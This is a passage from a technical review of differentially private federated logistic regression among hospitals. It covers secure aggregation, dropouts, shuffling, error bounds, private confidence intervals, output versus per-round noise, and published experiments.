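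Jayaraman and colleagues also compare the noise of six methods for 100 parties with 500 records each, at ε = 0.5, λ = 0.01 and T = 100. Their formulas for the two gradient methods omit the factor 2√ln(1/δ), about 5.3 at δ = 0.001, which their theorem includes. The last column includes it.

| Where the noise enters | Published value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Average of finished models, scaled to the smallest site alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
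| Each site's finished model | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Each site's loss function | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| Each site's gradient, every round | 0.0057 | 0.030 |
| Average of finished models, in the joint computation | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| Average gradient, in the joint computation, every round | 0.00057 | 0.0030 |

The joint gradient method still has the least noise, but the methods that add noise once have less than 3 times as much, down from 14 times. Noise in every round also affects a model differently from noise added once, so the values don't directly predict accuracy.

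*Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* (Pentyala, Railsback and colleagues, 2022) moves the entire training into the joint computation and adds noise to the finished logistic regression. This approach also works when institutions hold different features of the same people. It requires much more computation, because the protocol has to carry out every multiplication on hidden numbers.

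### Sites that drop out

Masks cancel only if every site sends its message. If hospital C in the earlier example loses its connection after A and B have sent theirs, the server gets 1 + 25 = 26 instead of 12 + 7 = 19, because the masks shared with C remain in the sum. In the protocol of Marcedone and colleagues, each site gives the others shares of its secrets in advance, and a large enough group of the remaining sites can use these shares to remove the leftover masks. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses the same kind of secret sharing for training across medical institutions.

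A few hospitals that are almost always online can also repeat the round without C. The failed sum is still masked, so it uses none of the privacy budget unless C gives its masks to the server.

Recovering the sum doesn't restore C's share of the noise. If one of the five hospitals were missing in every round, ε would be 1.13 for patients at the other four. Sites can count likely dropouts in T, but then the average has unnecessary noise whenever every site takes part.

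Dropouts have a different effect on noise that is supposed to cancel, because part of it then stays in the average. In the scheme of Imtiaz and colleagues, losing one of five hospitals raises the total noise from 0.0053 to 0.0083. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon, 2025) limits this damage by having each party release its value gradually over many messages, which allows smaller cancelling terms. The protocol needs neither a server nor secure aggregation, and it is about as accurate as a trusted party if nobody leaves permanently.

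### Computing time and traffic

Masking takes almost no time for a logistic regression. Heikkilä and colleagues generated one mask value in about 1.2 microseconds on an ordinary server processor. Each of the five hospitals needs 84 mask values per round, four for each of its 21 coordinates, so generating them takes about a tenth of a millisecond. A neural network with a million coefficients would need almost five seconds per round.

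Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues point out in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* that the work per site in the 2017 protocol grows in proportion to the number of participants. In their own protocol, it grows far more slowly, which helps networks of thousands of phones but makes little difference to five hospitals.

Recent systems provide less evidence about overhead than their number suggests. *DP-Hype* assumes that secure summation adds little overhead. The 2026 system of Wei and colleagues splits each noisy gradient into shares for several servers, so traffic grows in proportion to the number of clients. They report higher accuracy than with local noise alone. Any improvement must come from adding less noise, because secret sharing returns the same noisy sum that the server could have calculated without it.

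The larger difficulty for hospitals is organisational. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists key management, coordination and failure handling as the burdens of secure aggregation, and rates its operational cost as medium. The paper still describes the method as often the most practical starting point for hospitals, and recommends adding differential privacy when they need a formal guarantee.

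### Shuffling the messages

A trusted shuffler, which hides who sent each message, can also bring accuracy close to that of central privacy.

Suppose the hospitals report whether each of their 10,000 patients had a complication, and reverse each answer with 25% probability. A single answer has a privacy loss of ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, because a true answer is three times as likely as a false one. After shuffling, the server learns only the number of yes answers. The random reversals give this number a standard deviation of 43, while changing one patient's outcome shifts its expected value by only 0.5. The shuffled answers therefore have an ε of about 0.03 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

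After correcting for the reversals, the server can estimate the true number of complications with a standard error of 87. A trusted server that added normally distributed noise to the exact count would have the same error for the same privacy guarantee. Without a shuffler, each answer would need an ε of 0.03 by itself, and the error would exceed 3,000.

Lowy and Razaviyayn prove a similar result for federated training. With a trusted shuffler, their algorithm achieves the best error rates possible under central privacy. But shuffling needs many messages. If five hospitals each send one average gradient, hiding the order of the five messages protects patients very little. Each hospital would have to send thousands of separately randomised messages per round. The shuffling experiments listed in a survey by Wei and colleagues involve 100 to 60,000 clients, far more than most groups of hospitals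 or banks have.

The shuffler must also keep the order secret. If it colludes with the server, the ε for each patient in the example returns to 1.1.

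## How far from the centralised fit must the result be?

Noise that hides one patient's record also blurs the pattern across all the records, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Theorists measure it by the excess risk. Let F(w) be the average loss of the coefficients w on new patients from the same population, and let F* be the lowest average loss that any permitted coefficients achieve. If a training procedure A turns the dataset X into coefficients A(X), its excess risk is

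E[F(A(X))] − F*.

The expectation E averages over the random choice of patients and over the noise. Centralised training without noise also has some excess risk, because 10,000 patients don't represent a population perfectly.

### The best possible rates

Lowy and Razaviyayn bound the excess risk of noisy gradient averaging with record-level privacy at each site. They assume that no gradient is longer than L and that training keeps the coefficients within a region of diameter D. For a convex loss, the excess risk is then at most of the order of

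(LD/√N) × [1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ)) / (εn)].

If the loss also has curvature of at least λ in every direction, which an L2 penalty guarantees, the bound becomes

(L²/(λN)) × [1/n + d ln(1/δ) / (ε²n²)].

The first term in each bracket is the sampling error, which is present even without noise. The second is the extra error due to privacy. Both formulas omit constant factors and some logarithms.

Lowy and Razaviyayn also prove that no procedure in a broad class can beat these rates on every problem, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the loss. Their proof converts site-level privacy into central privacy. If the sites' datasets were randomly reassigned among the sites before each round, the whole procedure would satisfy central privacy at a smaller level ε′, about ε/√N. Bassily and colleagues had shown in 2019 that central privacy at level ε′ leads to an excess expected loss of at least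 √d/(ε′nN) on the hardest convex problems. Substituting ε′ = ε/√N gives √d/(εn√N). If all sites draw their patients from the same population, the reassignment doesn't change the expected loss, so the same bound applies to the original procedure.

This argument applies only when the records are independent and come from one population, ε is at most √N for N hospitals (2.2 for five), and δ is well below one over the total number of records. The bound covers procedures that contact each site once. It also covers procedures that contact sites repeatedly, if their privacy analysis uses the standard composition theorems, as it does for noisy gradient averaging. The bound might not apply to a method with a different kind of privacy proof.

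Hospitals rarely have identical populations, but Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited*, reached the same rate for convex losses however much the sites differ. For smooth losses such as logistic loss, they also reduced the number of rounds from order nN to order (nN)^(1/4). For the five hospitals, this is a reduction from 10,000 rounds to 10, ignoring constants.

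The table compares the privacy terms, leaving out logarithms, for the five hospitals at ε = 1 and L = D = 1. Local privacy corresponds to 10,000 sites with one record each.

| Guarantee | Convex loss | Value in the example | Loss with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central privacy | √d/(εnN) | 0.0005 | d/(ε²n²N²) |
| Record-level privacy at each site | √d/(εn√N) | 0.0010 | d/(ε²n²N) |
| Local privacy | √d/(ε√(nN)) | 0.046 | d/(ε²nN) |

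For convex losses, record-level privacy at each site adds √N times as much error as central privacy, and their noise levels differ by the same factor. It still adds far less error than local privacy.

### When privacy costs little

The sampling term for a convex loss is 1/√(nN), or 0.01 in the example. The site-level privacy term is smaller whenever

d < ε²n.

The number of sites cancels, so recruiting more hospitals reduces both errors but doesn't change which is larger. Lowy and Razaviyayn describe the case where d is below the limit ε²n as "privacy for free". In the example, d is 21, far below the limit of 2,000. At ε = 0.1, the limit falls to 20 and the condition fails.

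Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Transfer Learning with Differential Privacy*, find a similar threshold for the coefficients of a linear regression. If all sites share the same true coefficients, the smallest achievable error is of the order of

√(d / Σ min(n_k, n_k²ε²/d)),

where the sum runs over the sites. A site with n_k records therefore counts as only n_k²ε²/d records when that number is smaller. At ε = 0.1 and d = 21, a hospital with 2,000 records counts as about 1,900, but a clinic with 200 counts as only 19. Small sites lose most of their value first.

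### Does the worst case apply to logistic regression?

The lower bound describes the hardest convex problem, and logistic regression may be easier. It is a generalised linear model, so its loss depends on the coefficients w only through w·x. If the patients' feature vectors x span only r of the d dimensions, noise in the other directions does not change any patient's prediction.

*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this fact to prove that the excess loss from noisy gradient descent depends on r instead of d. *The Power of Sampling* (2021) gives the rate for a single dataset as √r/(εn). A study with 20,000 gene measurements on 1,000 patients has an r of at most 1,000, so the worst-case formula overstates the excess loss by a factor of at least about 4.5.

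The saving requires training without a limit on the size of the coefficients. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) explains that the √d lower bounds came from problems in which training pulls the coefficients back into a bounded region after each step. In those problems, the lower bounds hold even if the gradients span few dimensions. Noise in irrelevant directions lengthens the coefficient vector, and if training then shrinks the whole vector to a permitted length, the relevant coefficients shrink too.

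This result doesn't help the five hospitals, because their 21 coordinates presumably span all 21 dimensions. A lower bound in *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited* (2022) grows with r until r reaches the order of nε, so a model with 21 useful features can't avoid the dependence on the number of features.

### The error in one coefficient

These rates don't tell a hospital how wrong its coefficient for blood pressure will be, but a rough calculation can. Suppose there is no penalty, every predicted probability is near 0.5, and all feature vectors have length 1. If the 21 coordinates are uncorrelated and equally large on average, each has a mean square of 1/21. The curvature of the loss is then the same in every direction:

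h = p(1 − p) × 1/21 = 1/84.

A coefficient fitted to M records has a standard error of √(1/(hM)) under the usual large-sample formula. For all 10,000 records, this is √(84/10,000) = 0.092.

The noise adds a second error. Near the minimum ŵ, the gradient for one coefficient is h(w − ŵ). Over a long run the steps nearly cancel, so the gradients and the noise must average out to almost zero. The average of the models from all rounds therefore misses ŵ by the average noise divided by h:

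84 × 0.0118/√50 = 0.140.

Xia, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that when training uses small random batches, the error of the averaged model splits into independent parts for sampling, batch selection and privacy noise. The batch selection part disappears when hospitals use every record in every round. The number of rounds, T, also cancels, because the required noise level σ grows with √T and averaging over the rounds divides the noise by √T.

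Independent errors combine by adding their squares, which gives these totals at ε = 1:

| Model | Sampling error | Noise error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, without noise | 0.092 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Federated, noise calibrated to the pooled data | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.111 |
| Federated, site-level noise | 0.092 | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| One hospital, without noise | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 |
| One hospital, with noise | 0.205 | 0.313 | 0.374 |

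With site-level noise, the error is almost twice that of the centralised fit. For a hospital that only wants a model for its own use, joining still reduces the error from 0.205 to 0.168, but below an ε of about 0.75 it would do better training alone without noise. A hospital that wants to publish its model with the same privacy guarantee must add noise whether or not it joins, and joining four others of equal size divides its error by √5 at any ε.

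Equal curvature is a favourable assumption. In the earlier example, the constant entry for the intercept was 0.71 and 30% of patients had complications. Each medical feature then has a mean square of at most 0.025 and a curvature of about 1/190. This multiplies sampling error by the square root of 190/84, or about 1.5, and noise error by 190/84, or about 2.3. The federated error becomes 0.35, compared with 0.31 for one hospital alone. Joining now reduces a hospital's error only if ε is above about 1.2. Correlated features have even less curvature in some directions, so hospitals should check the curvature on public data before they agree on a privacy budget.

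The step size matters too. With a step size of 4, which is safe for any data, the average of the models over 50 rounds would still lie more than a third of the way back towards the starting point, because it includes the early models. The final model would be a better choice, with a noise error of 0.154 and 9% of the initial distance remaining.

The noise contributes 2.3 times as much variance as sampling, although d is only about 1% of ε²n, because comparing d with ε²n leaves out constant factors. Here the ratio of the two variances is 16d/(nμ²), or about 220 times d/(ε²n), where μ = 0.268 is the Gaussian privacy parameter for ε = 1. Each hospital would need about 4,700 records for the two variances to be equal, and 47,000 for the noise to add only a tenth to the sampling variance.

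Predictions suffer much less than coefficients. An error of size e in all 21 coefficients raises the average loss by about

½ × 21 × e²/84 = e²/8.

The excess risk is therefore 0.0035 with site-level noise and 0.0011 without noise. The difference of about 0.0025 is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from predicting a 50% risk for every patient. A single feature with a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome lowers the loss by about 0.02. The noise may hardly affect how well a hospital can rank patients by risk, but it may prevent a researcher from determining whether one drug raises the risk.

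### Why ordinary standard errors are too small

Standard software calculates a coefficient's standard error from the curvature and the number of records. For the federated model it would report 0.092, but the actual standard error is 0.168. A nominal 95% confidence interval would therefore contain the true coefficient only about 72% of the time, and a test at the 5% level would declare a feature with no effect significant about 28% of the time.

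The ordinary formula for confidence intervals becomes more accurate as hospitals collect more records. Avella Medina, Bradshaw and Loh (2021), in *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization*, prove that the error from privacy noise falls roughly as 1/n, while sampling error falls as 1/√n. The formula is therefore correct in the limit. With 20,000 records at each hospital, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true coefficient about 92% of the time.

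Correcting the width of the interval doesn't help if clipping has biased the coefficient. Avella Medina and colleagues confirmed in simulated logistic regressions that more records don't remove this bias. Instead of clipping, they recommend multiplying each record's loss by a weight that depends only on its features, such as the smaller of 1 and 2/‖x‖². This bounds the gradient without introducing the bias, because patients with the same features get the same weight, and at the true coefficients their errors p − y still average to zero.

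A penalty also biases the coefficients. With a curvature of 1/84, a penalty of λ = 0.01 would shrink every coefficient by 46%, so an interval around the penalised estimate could miss the true value. With λ = 0.0001, the shrinkage would be under 1%.

### Confidence intervals that include the noise

Avella Medina and colleagues start from the "sandwich" formula for the variance of a fitted coefficient vector,

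V = M⁻¹ Q M⁻¹ / n.

Here M is the average curvature matrix and Q is the average of each record's gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Both depend on patients' records, so releasing them requires noise and uses privacy budget. The method adds a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise to each, and raises any eigenvalue that the noise pushed below a small positive limit. If the training run and the two matrices each have privacy parameter μ, their combined parameter is √3·μ. For the five hospitals, ε would rise from 1 to 1.8.

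The method assumes a single dataset, but each hospital could add noise to its own two matrices, M and Q, and the server could average them. With 21 coefficients, the noise could then shift Q by about 0.015 in some directions, more than its actual value of 0.012. If the hospitals assume the logistic model is correct, so that Q equals M, they could release M alone and keep ε at about 1.5.

The sandwich formula still leaves out the noise from training, so Avella Medina and colleagues add twice the variance of the noise in one step. In simulated linear regressions, this brought the coverage of 95% intervals closer to 95%, especially in small samples. The correction would be too small for the five hospitals. At a step size of 4, each round reduces earlier errors by only 5%, so the final model contains about 11 times the noise variance of one round, and the correction adds only two times. The hospitals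 know σ exactly, so they can calculate the missing variance directly once they have an estimate of the curvature.

Xia and colleagues do this for averaged models with a plug-in formula that includes all three parts of the variance. Their other method, random scaling, estimates the interval's width from how much the models vary during training. Both methods reached their nominal coverage in simulations. Random scaling needs no separate estimate of M and Q, but its theory covers small random batches. In full-batch training, the models vary around their path only because of the privacy noise, so their variation contains no information about sampling error.

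Recent federated methods also include the noise in their intervals, but for other models. *Federated Learning of Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (Cai, Hu and Wu, 2025) estimates quantiles such as the median from noisy gradients and lets each site choose its own privacy budget. Its intervals use self-normalisation, which, like random scaling, avoids estimating extra quantities. *High-Dimensional Differentially Private Quantile Regression* (2025) adds the variance of the final privacy noise to the interval. This widens the interval and makes the test less powerful, but the coverage stays correct even when the noise is as large as the sampling error.

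*Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* proves that its estimates are approximately normal as the number of sites grows, even if each site stays small. Five hospitals are too few to rely on that result.

The exponential mechanism instead draws the coefficients at random, with a probability density proportional to e^(−kF), where F is here the average loss on the records and the privacy budget sets k. In *Private Confidence Regions for M-Estimation via Exponential Mechanism Asymptotics*, Chen, Cho and Awan (2026) show that the randomness of the draw and the sampling error are independent in large samples, so their variances add. They also correct for the bias from the penalty, which logistic regression needs here because the privacy proof requires curvature for every possible dataset. Their intervals approached nominal coverage faster than those of competing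 private methods. However, the mechanism needs the loss on all the records together, so hospitals would have to run it inside a secure joint computation.

Researchers who need only one odds ratio can avoid fitting a full model. With a single yes-or-no feature, the logistic coefficient is the logarithm of the odds ratio, which depends on four counts: patients with and without the feature, each with and without the complication. Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, use noisy counts to derive intervals that account for both sampling error and privacy noise.

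For the five hospitals at ε = 1, each of the four totals would have noise with a standard deviation of about 12. If each group contains 2,500 patients, the noise adds only 6% to the variance of the log odds ratio. If one group contains 30 patients, the noise in its count adds an error of about 0.39 to the log odds ratio, twice the sampling error from that group. The result also doesn't adjust for age or any other feature, and that adjustment is usually the reason for fitting a regression.

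## Is it better to add noise once, at the end?

In output perturbation, each hospital fits a logistic regression to its own patients without noise, adds noise to the finished coefficients and sends them to the server, which averages them. This takes one round instead of 50, but for the five hospitals it leaves about twice as much noise in the final model as adding noise in every round. The size of the difference depends mainly on the penalty λ.

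### How far one patient can move the fit

Without a penalty, one record can move the coefficients arbitrarily far, as in the earlier example of a diagnosis code that only one patient has. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni (2008), in *Privacy-preserving logistic regression*, proved that with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and feature vectors of length at most 1, replacing one of n records moves the fitted coefficients by at most 2/(nλ).

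Chaudhuri and colleagues later gave a short proof. Let F be the penalised loss on the original records, with its minimum at w₁, and let F′ be the loss after the replacement, with its minimum at w₂. The two losses differ in one record, so their gradients differ by at most 2/n at any point. The gradient of F′ is zero at w₂, so the gradient of F there has length at most 2/n. But the penalty gives F a curvature of at least λ in every direction, so its gradient grows by at least λ per unit of distance from w₁:

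λ‖w₂ − w₁‖² ≤ (∇F(w₂) − ∇F(w₁))·(w₂ − w₁) ≤ (2/n)‖w₂ − w₁‖.

Dividing by λ‖w₂ − w₁‖ gives the limit. With 2,000 records and λ = 0.01, it is 0.1.

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni use noise with a random direction and a gamma-distributed length, which needs no δ. At ε = 1, its standard deviation is 0.47 per coefficient. Gaussian noise with the five hospitals' budget (ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 0.268) needs σ = 0.1/0.268 = 0.373. A larger regularisation penalty reduces both standard deviations. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni point out that regularisation therefore helps privacy as well as reducing overfitting.

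The proof assumes that each hospital reaches the exact minimum, but software only gets close to it. This is a small problem for output perturbation. *Efficient Private ERM for Smooth Objectives* (2017) bounds the sensitivity after a finite number of gradient steps. Two neighbouring runs of gradient descent from the same starting point also stay within 2/(nλ) of each other. With a safe step size η, each step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − ηλ and adds at most 2η/n.

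### Adding the noise to the loss

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni's second method, objective perturbation, adds a random linear term b·w/n to the loss before minimising it. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so anyone who knows the records can work out b from the released coefficients. For the same coefficients, replacing one record changes b by at most 2, which limits how much the output's probability can change. The 2008 proof left out a factor for how the replacement changes the scaling of the map from b to the coefficients. Chaudhuri and colleagues later added this factor, which uses up 2 ln(1 + 1/(4nλ)) of ε, or 0.025 for one of the five hospitals.

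The linear term in objective perturbation shifts the minimum by roughly b/n divided by the actual curvature, which comes from both the penalty and the data. Output perturbation must add enough noise to cover the case where the data add no curvature. In Chaudhuri and Monteleoni's simulation with 17,500 separable points, ten features and λ = 0.01, objective perturbation misclassified 14% of test points and output perturbation 30%, compared with almost none without noise. But *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (Dwork, Tankala and Zhang, 2024) found settings where output perturbation does better on average, in models with about as many coefficients as records.

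Stopping short of the minimum is a more serious problem here, because the proof can recover b only if the gradient is exactly zero. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) proves a privacy guarantee for ordinary gradient descent that stops after finitely many steps, with b drawn once at the start. The extra privacy loss shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. The guarantee covers only the last step's coefficients, so a hospital would have to run the whole descent without revealing the earlier ones. *Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026) also allows approximate solutions, and it drops the assumption of bounded gradients, which logistic regression already satisfies once the features are scaled.

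### Several hospitals, one average

Pathak, Rane and Raj (2010), in *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers*, extended output perturbation to multiple sites. Each site fits its own model, and a cryptographic protocol averages the models and adds one noise vector. The noise is as large as the smallest site would need to publish its model alone. For five hospitals of equal size, this rule would add Gaussian noise of 0.373 to the average. It would be better for each hospital to add noise of that size to its own model, because averaging would then reduce the noise to 0.167. The paper also makes the scaling error described earlier, applying the Euclidean limit to independent Laplace draws.

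Jayaraman and colleagues noticed that one record moves the average of N models 1/N as far as it moves its own site's model. Noise added inside a joint computation can therefore be N times smaller than in Pathak and colleagues' method, or 0.075 for the five hospitals. As in Jayaraman and colleagues' gradient method, the noise doesn't depend on the size of the smallest site if the sites are weighted by their number of records. A record at site k moves that site's model by at most 2/(n_kλ), and multiplying this by the weight n_k/M gives 2/(Mλ) at every site, where M is the total number of records.

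### The same penalty with noise in every round

Noise added in every round reaches the coefficients divided by the full curvature, λ + h, where h is the data's contribution. In the earlier calculation h was 1/84, or 0.0119. With λ = 0.01, the average of the models over a long run has noise of

(0.0118/√50) / (0.0100 + 0.0119) = 0.076.

This is less than half of 0.167 and requires no cryptography. Output perturbation divides the same quantity by λ alone, so its noise is 1 + h/λ times as large.

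The penalty also shrinks the coefficients by a share of about λ/(λ + h), whichever method the hospitals use. With the 46% shrinkage calculated earlier for λ = 0.01, a patient with a true risk of 88% would get a prediction of roughly 75%. The table shows the shrinkage and the noise in the averaged model for three penalties. "Joint" means the hospitals calibrate the noise to their average and hide the separate messages.

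| λ | Shrinkage | Once, separate | Once, joint | Every round, separate | Every round, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 0.017 | 0.0075 | 0.015 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01 | 46% | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| 0.001 | 8% | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.129 | 0.058 |

The two methods are nearly equal only when the penalty is strong enough to remove most of the signal. To get coefficients close to the unpenalised ones, the hospitals need a small λ, at which output perturbation adds far more noise. In a run of exactly 50 rounds at λ = 0.01, the final model is again the better choice. Its noise with separate protection is 0.113, still below 0.167.

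Hospitals can narrow the gap at small λ by stopping early. After T local steps, the distance between two neighbouring runs is at most

(2/(nλ)) × (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T).

With λ = 0.001 and 50 steps of the largest safe size, this is 0.18 instead of 1.0, and the joint noise falls from 0.75 to 0.135. The final model after 50 noisy rounds would have noise of 0.066.

### Averaging models that were fitted separately

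Output perturbation has a second error that adding noise in every round avoids. The average of five models, each fitted at one site, is not the model fitted to all the records. Pathak and colleagues state that the two differ by at most (N − 1)/(nλ), where N is the number of sites and n is the number of records at the smallest site. This limit can't hold when sites differ. In the earlier example, two hospitals had complication rates of 10% and 50%, and the model had only an intercept. With 10,000 patients at each hospital and λ = 0.001, the stated limit is 0.1, but the average intercept is −1.09 and the pooled one is −0.84, a gap of about 0.24. More patients would lower the limit without closing the gap. Jayaraman and colleagues base their accuracy bound for output perturbation on the same analysis.

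Small sites can bias the averaged model even if all sites have similar patients. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang cite a finding that logistic regression can be biased when there are only five or ten records per coefficient. Averaging many such models cancels their random errors but keeps the bias they share. In Jayaraman and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 parties, output perturbation in a joint computation did about as well as the joint gradient method at detecting network attacks. In a linear regression that predicted donations, output perturbation lost accuracy because the data were split among so many parties.

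A strong penalty reduces this error too. It keeps the coefficients near zero, where each site's solution is approximately its average gradient at zero divided by −λ. Averaging the sites' solutions then gives approximately the pooled solution. Kirschte, Meiser and colleagues (2022), in *Private Blind Model Averaging*, prove a similar result for support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier. In their experiments, averaging worked on data that tolerate a strong penalty but failed on data that need a weak one. They also tested averaging on three image datasets with softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. Averaging the models almost matched gradient averaging with secure summation on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but fell short on two datasets with many more classes.

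Pathak and colleagues' experiment used such a strong penalty. They divided 32,561 census records among five parties and predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. As ε grew, the test error approached that of the pooled model, and it did so fastest when the parties had equal numbers of records. With λ = 1 in their formula, the penalty has at least eight times the curvature that logistic loss can reach with feature vectors of length 1. The averaged and pooled models would then be close almost regardless of how the records were divided.

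### One secure sum instead of thousands

Bao, Gao and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison of the two approaches for federated logistic regression in *Communication Efficient and Differentially Private Logistic Regression under the Distributed Setting*. They argue that adding noise in every round wastes privacy budget, because each round uses more of the budget on the same records and because standard accounting ignores the smoothness and curvature of the loss. They cite earlier work in which output perturbation, which adds noise once at the end, was more accurate on a single dataset for the same privacy.

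In this method, each site shuffles its records, divides them into batches and trains without noise, using a step size that decreases over time. At regular intervals, it replaces its model with an average of recent ones. When training ends, the site rounds the change in its coefficients to whole numbers and adds Skellam noise, and one secure aggregation reveals the sum across sites. The privacy analysis accounts for the way later steps shrink the influence of a record in an early batch. Because the shuffle is random, the analysis can also average over the record's possible positions.

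Bao and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, using 60% of the records for training:

| Dataset | Records | Sites | Training records per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 700 | 5 | 84 |
| MAGIC Gamma Telescope | 20,000 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Adult (census income) | 50,000 | 20 | 1,500 |
| ACSIncome (five US states) | 500,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The experiments used δ = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.001, varied ε from 0.08 to 2.56 and averaged ten runs. Accuracy was similar to that of a method that also uses secure aggregation but adds Skellam noise to the gradients in every round. At the larger values of ε, accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points below that of centralised training with or without noise. On the Adult dataset, the single-round method reached 82.5% accuracy at ε = 1.28, while the Skellam method needed up to 2,690 rounds, depending on ε and the target accuracy.

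The comparison exaggerates how many rounds logistic regression needs. The competing method used 0.34% of the records per round and a step size of 0.1, although a step size of about 4 would have been safe because Bao and colleagues scale all feature vectors to length 1. They say they didn't tune the settings to favour any method, so better settings might also have raised the competitor's accuracy.

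Accuracy fell when they divided the same records among more sites. The decline began above 20 sites on the Adult dataset and above one site on MAGIC. They attribute this to local models that don't converge on so few records. When the five states kept their unequal numbers of records, the one-round method beat the competing method by a large margin, at an ε calculated for California, the largest site.

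### Communication and new patients

Using one round instead of thousands is a decisive advantage for phones, but it saves little traffic for five hospitals, since 50 masked updates of 21 coefficients come to about 3 kilobytes per hospital. The benefit for hospitals is mostly organisational, because staff have to run the cryptographic protocol only once and a hospital can't drop out halfway through training. Bao and colleagues add that every extra round gives an eavesdropper another chance. The noise also has the same known variance for every coefficient, so a researcher can add that variance to the squared standard error.

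Adding noise in every round is more flexible when new patients arrive. If the hospitals refit at λ = 0.01 and release a second model with the same output noise, ε rises from 1 to about 1.5 for patients in both fits. With noise in every round, the server can instead continue from the old model for ten more rounds, which raises ε to only about 1.1 for the same patients and moves the model around 60% of the way to the new minimum.

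### Recent one-round methods

A single release needs less noise than each of many releases of the same quantity. Under exact accounting, one gradient needs only a seventh of the noise that each of 50 gradients needs. However, no later round can correct an error. The survey *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (2025) warns that too much noise in a single round can severely damage a model. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) replaces the Gaussian distribution in output perturbation to try to reduce the noise. In tests of logistic regression and support vector machines on six datasets, it reports a lower loss than with classic Gaussian noise at the same privacy parameters.

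Other methods send summaries of the records instead of fitted models. *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (2026) recovers the pooled linear regression exactly, no matter how the records are divided among sites, because the solution depends only on sums of products of features and outcomes. Sites add noise to these sums once. Logistic regression can't be reduced to a fixed set of sums in this way, because each patient's gradient depends on the current coefficients through the predicted probability p.

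Health researchers use approximations instead. The scoping review *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space* describes ODAL, a one-shot algorithm for logistic regression based on summary statistics, and several successors. It finds that distributed regression methods consistently give estimates close to those from pooled data. Hospitals would still have to add noise to the summaries to achieve differential privacy.

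*The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026) describes another method, in which sites send the number of records in each class and sums of their features and feature products, and the server computes a classifier from the totals. One version is linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that the features in each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariances in every class. Under that assumption, the log-odds are a linear function of the features, as in logistic regression, so the hospitals could get logistic coefficients from one noisy sum. Yes-or-no features such as diagnosis codes don't follow a normal distribution, so the coefficients may be wrong even without noise.

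## How much accuracy has been lost on real data?

In published experiments, federation without noise usually reduces the accuracy of logistic regression only slightly. The loss due to noise is harder to determine, because most studies that report a small loss either allow a very large ε or add less noise than their stated ε requires.

### Four baselines

A noisy federated model can be less accurate than a centralised one for several reasons. Four other models help to separate them:

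- A model trained at one site alone shows whether that site gained anything by joining.
- A federated model without noise shows how much accuracy the noise cost.
- A centralised model without noise, compared with the noise-free federated model, shows what federation itself cost.
- A centralised model with noise shows what the sites lose by each protecting its own records instead of trusting one party.

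None of the studies below includes all four baselines. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) predicts HIV infection from survey answers in 13 European cities and includes every baseline except centralised training with noise. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* (Das, Rafiei and colleagues, 2026) includes the same three for linear regression. *Federated Logistic Regression with Enhanced Privacy* and the sepsis study by Tian and colleagues lack both centralised training with noise and a single-site model. Bao and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, did include centralised training with noise.

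### What federation costs without noise

Sadilek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-first health research with federated learning*, refitted eight published health studies. They treated each patient as a client and, where the data allowed, also grouped patients by country, community or treatment centre. In an Italian COVID-19 registry with 9,275 records, the odds ratio for hospitalisation of women compared with men was 0.35 in the original study and in both federated versions. For people with a recent cancer diagnosis, the odds ratio was 1.88 in the original study, 1.99 with separate patients and 2.07 with groups. These differences are small compared with the original confidence interval of 1.36 to 2.60.

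The federated result differed greatly from the original in one dataset, which covered 3,342 tuberculosis patients. The coefficient linking HIV to tuberculosis outside the lungs was 1.16 in the original model but 0.15 when the data stayed in groups, so the odds ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.2. Sadilek and colleagues attribute this to an under-specified problem, meaning that the data do not determine the coefficients well. Given this difference, their statement that federation led to the original conclusion in every dataset is too strong.

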